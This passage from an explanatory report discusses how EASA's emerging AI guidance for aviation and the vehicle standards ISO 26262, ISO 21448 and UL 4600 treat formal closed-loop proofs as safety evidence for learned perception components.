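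The work was still under way in September 2026. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that its approach was human-centered, risk-based and covered the whole life cycle of a system. It also listed a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

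Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology. EASA's framework asks developers to define an operational design domain for the learned component but does not prescribe the tools for meeting its objectives. How much a formal proof counts as evidence is therefore not fixed. A developer could offer one to support premise 1, and checking premise 3 would start from the stated operating conditions. Premise 2 would need separate evidence that the model matches the aircraft.

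The main road-vehicle standards also do not make a closed-loop proof a condition of compliance. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in vehicle electronics, recommends but does not require formal verification for software in its higher risk classes, and this verification covers code rather than a whole loop with a camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misled by glare. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. A manufacturer that relied on a closed-loop proof in a safety case would have to defend the surrogate, the brake constants and the delays as separate claims, each with its own measurements.
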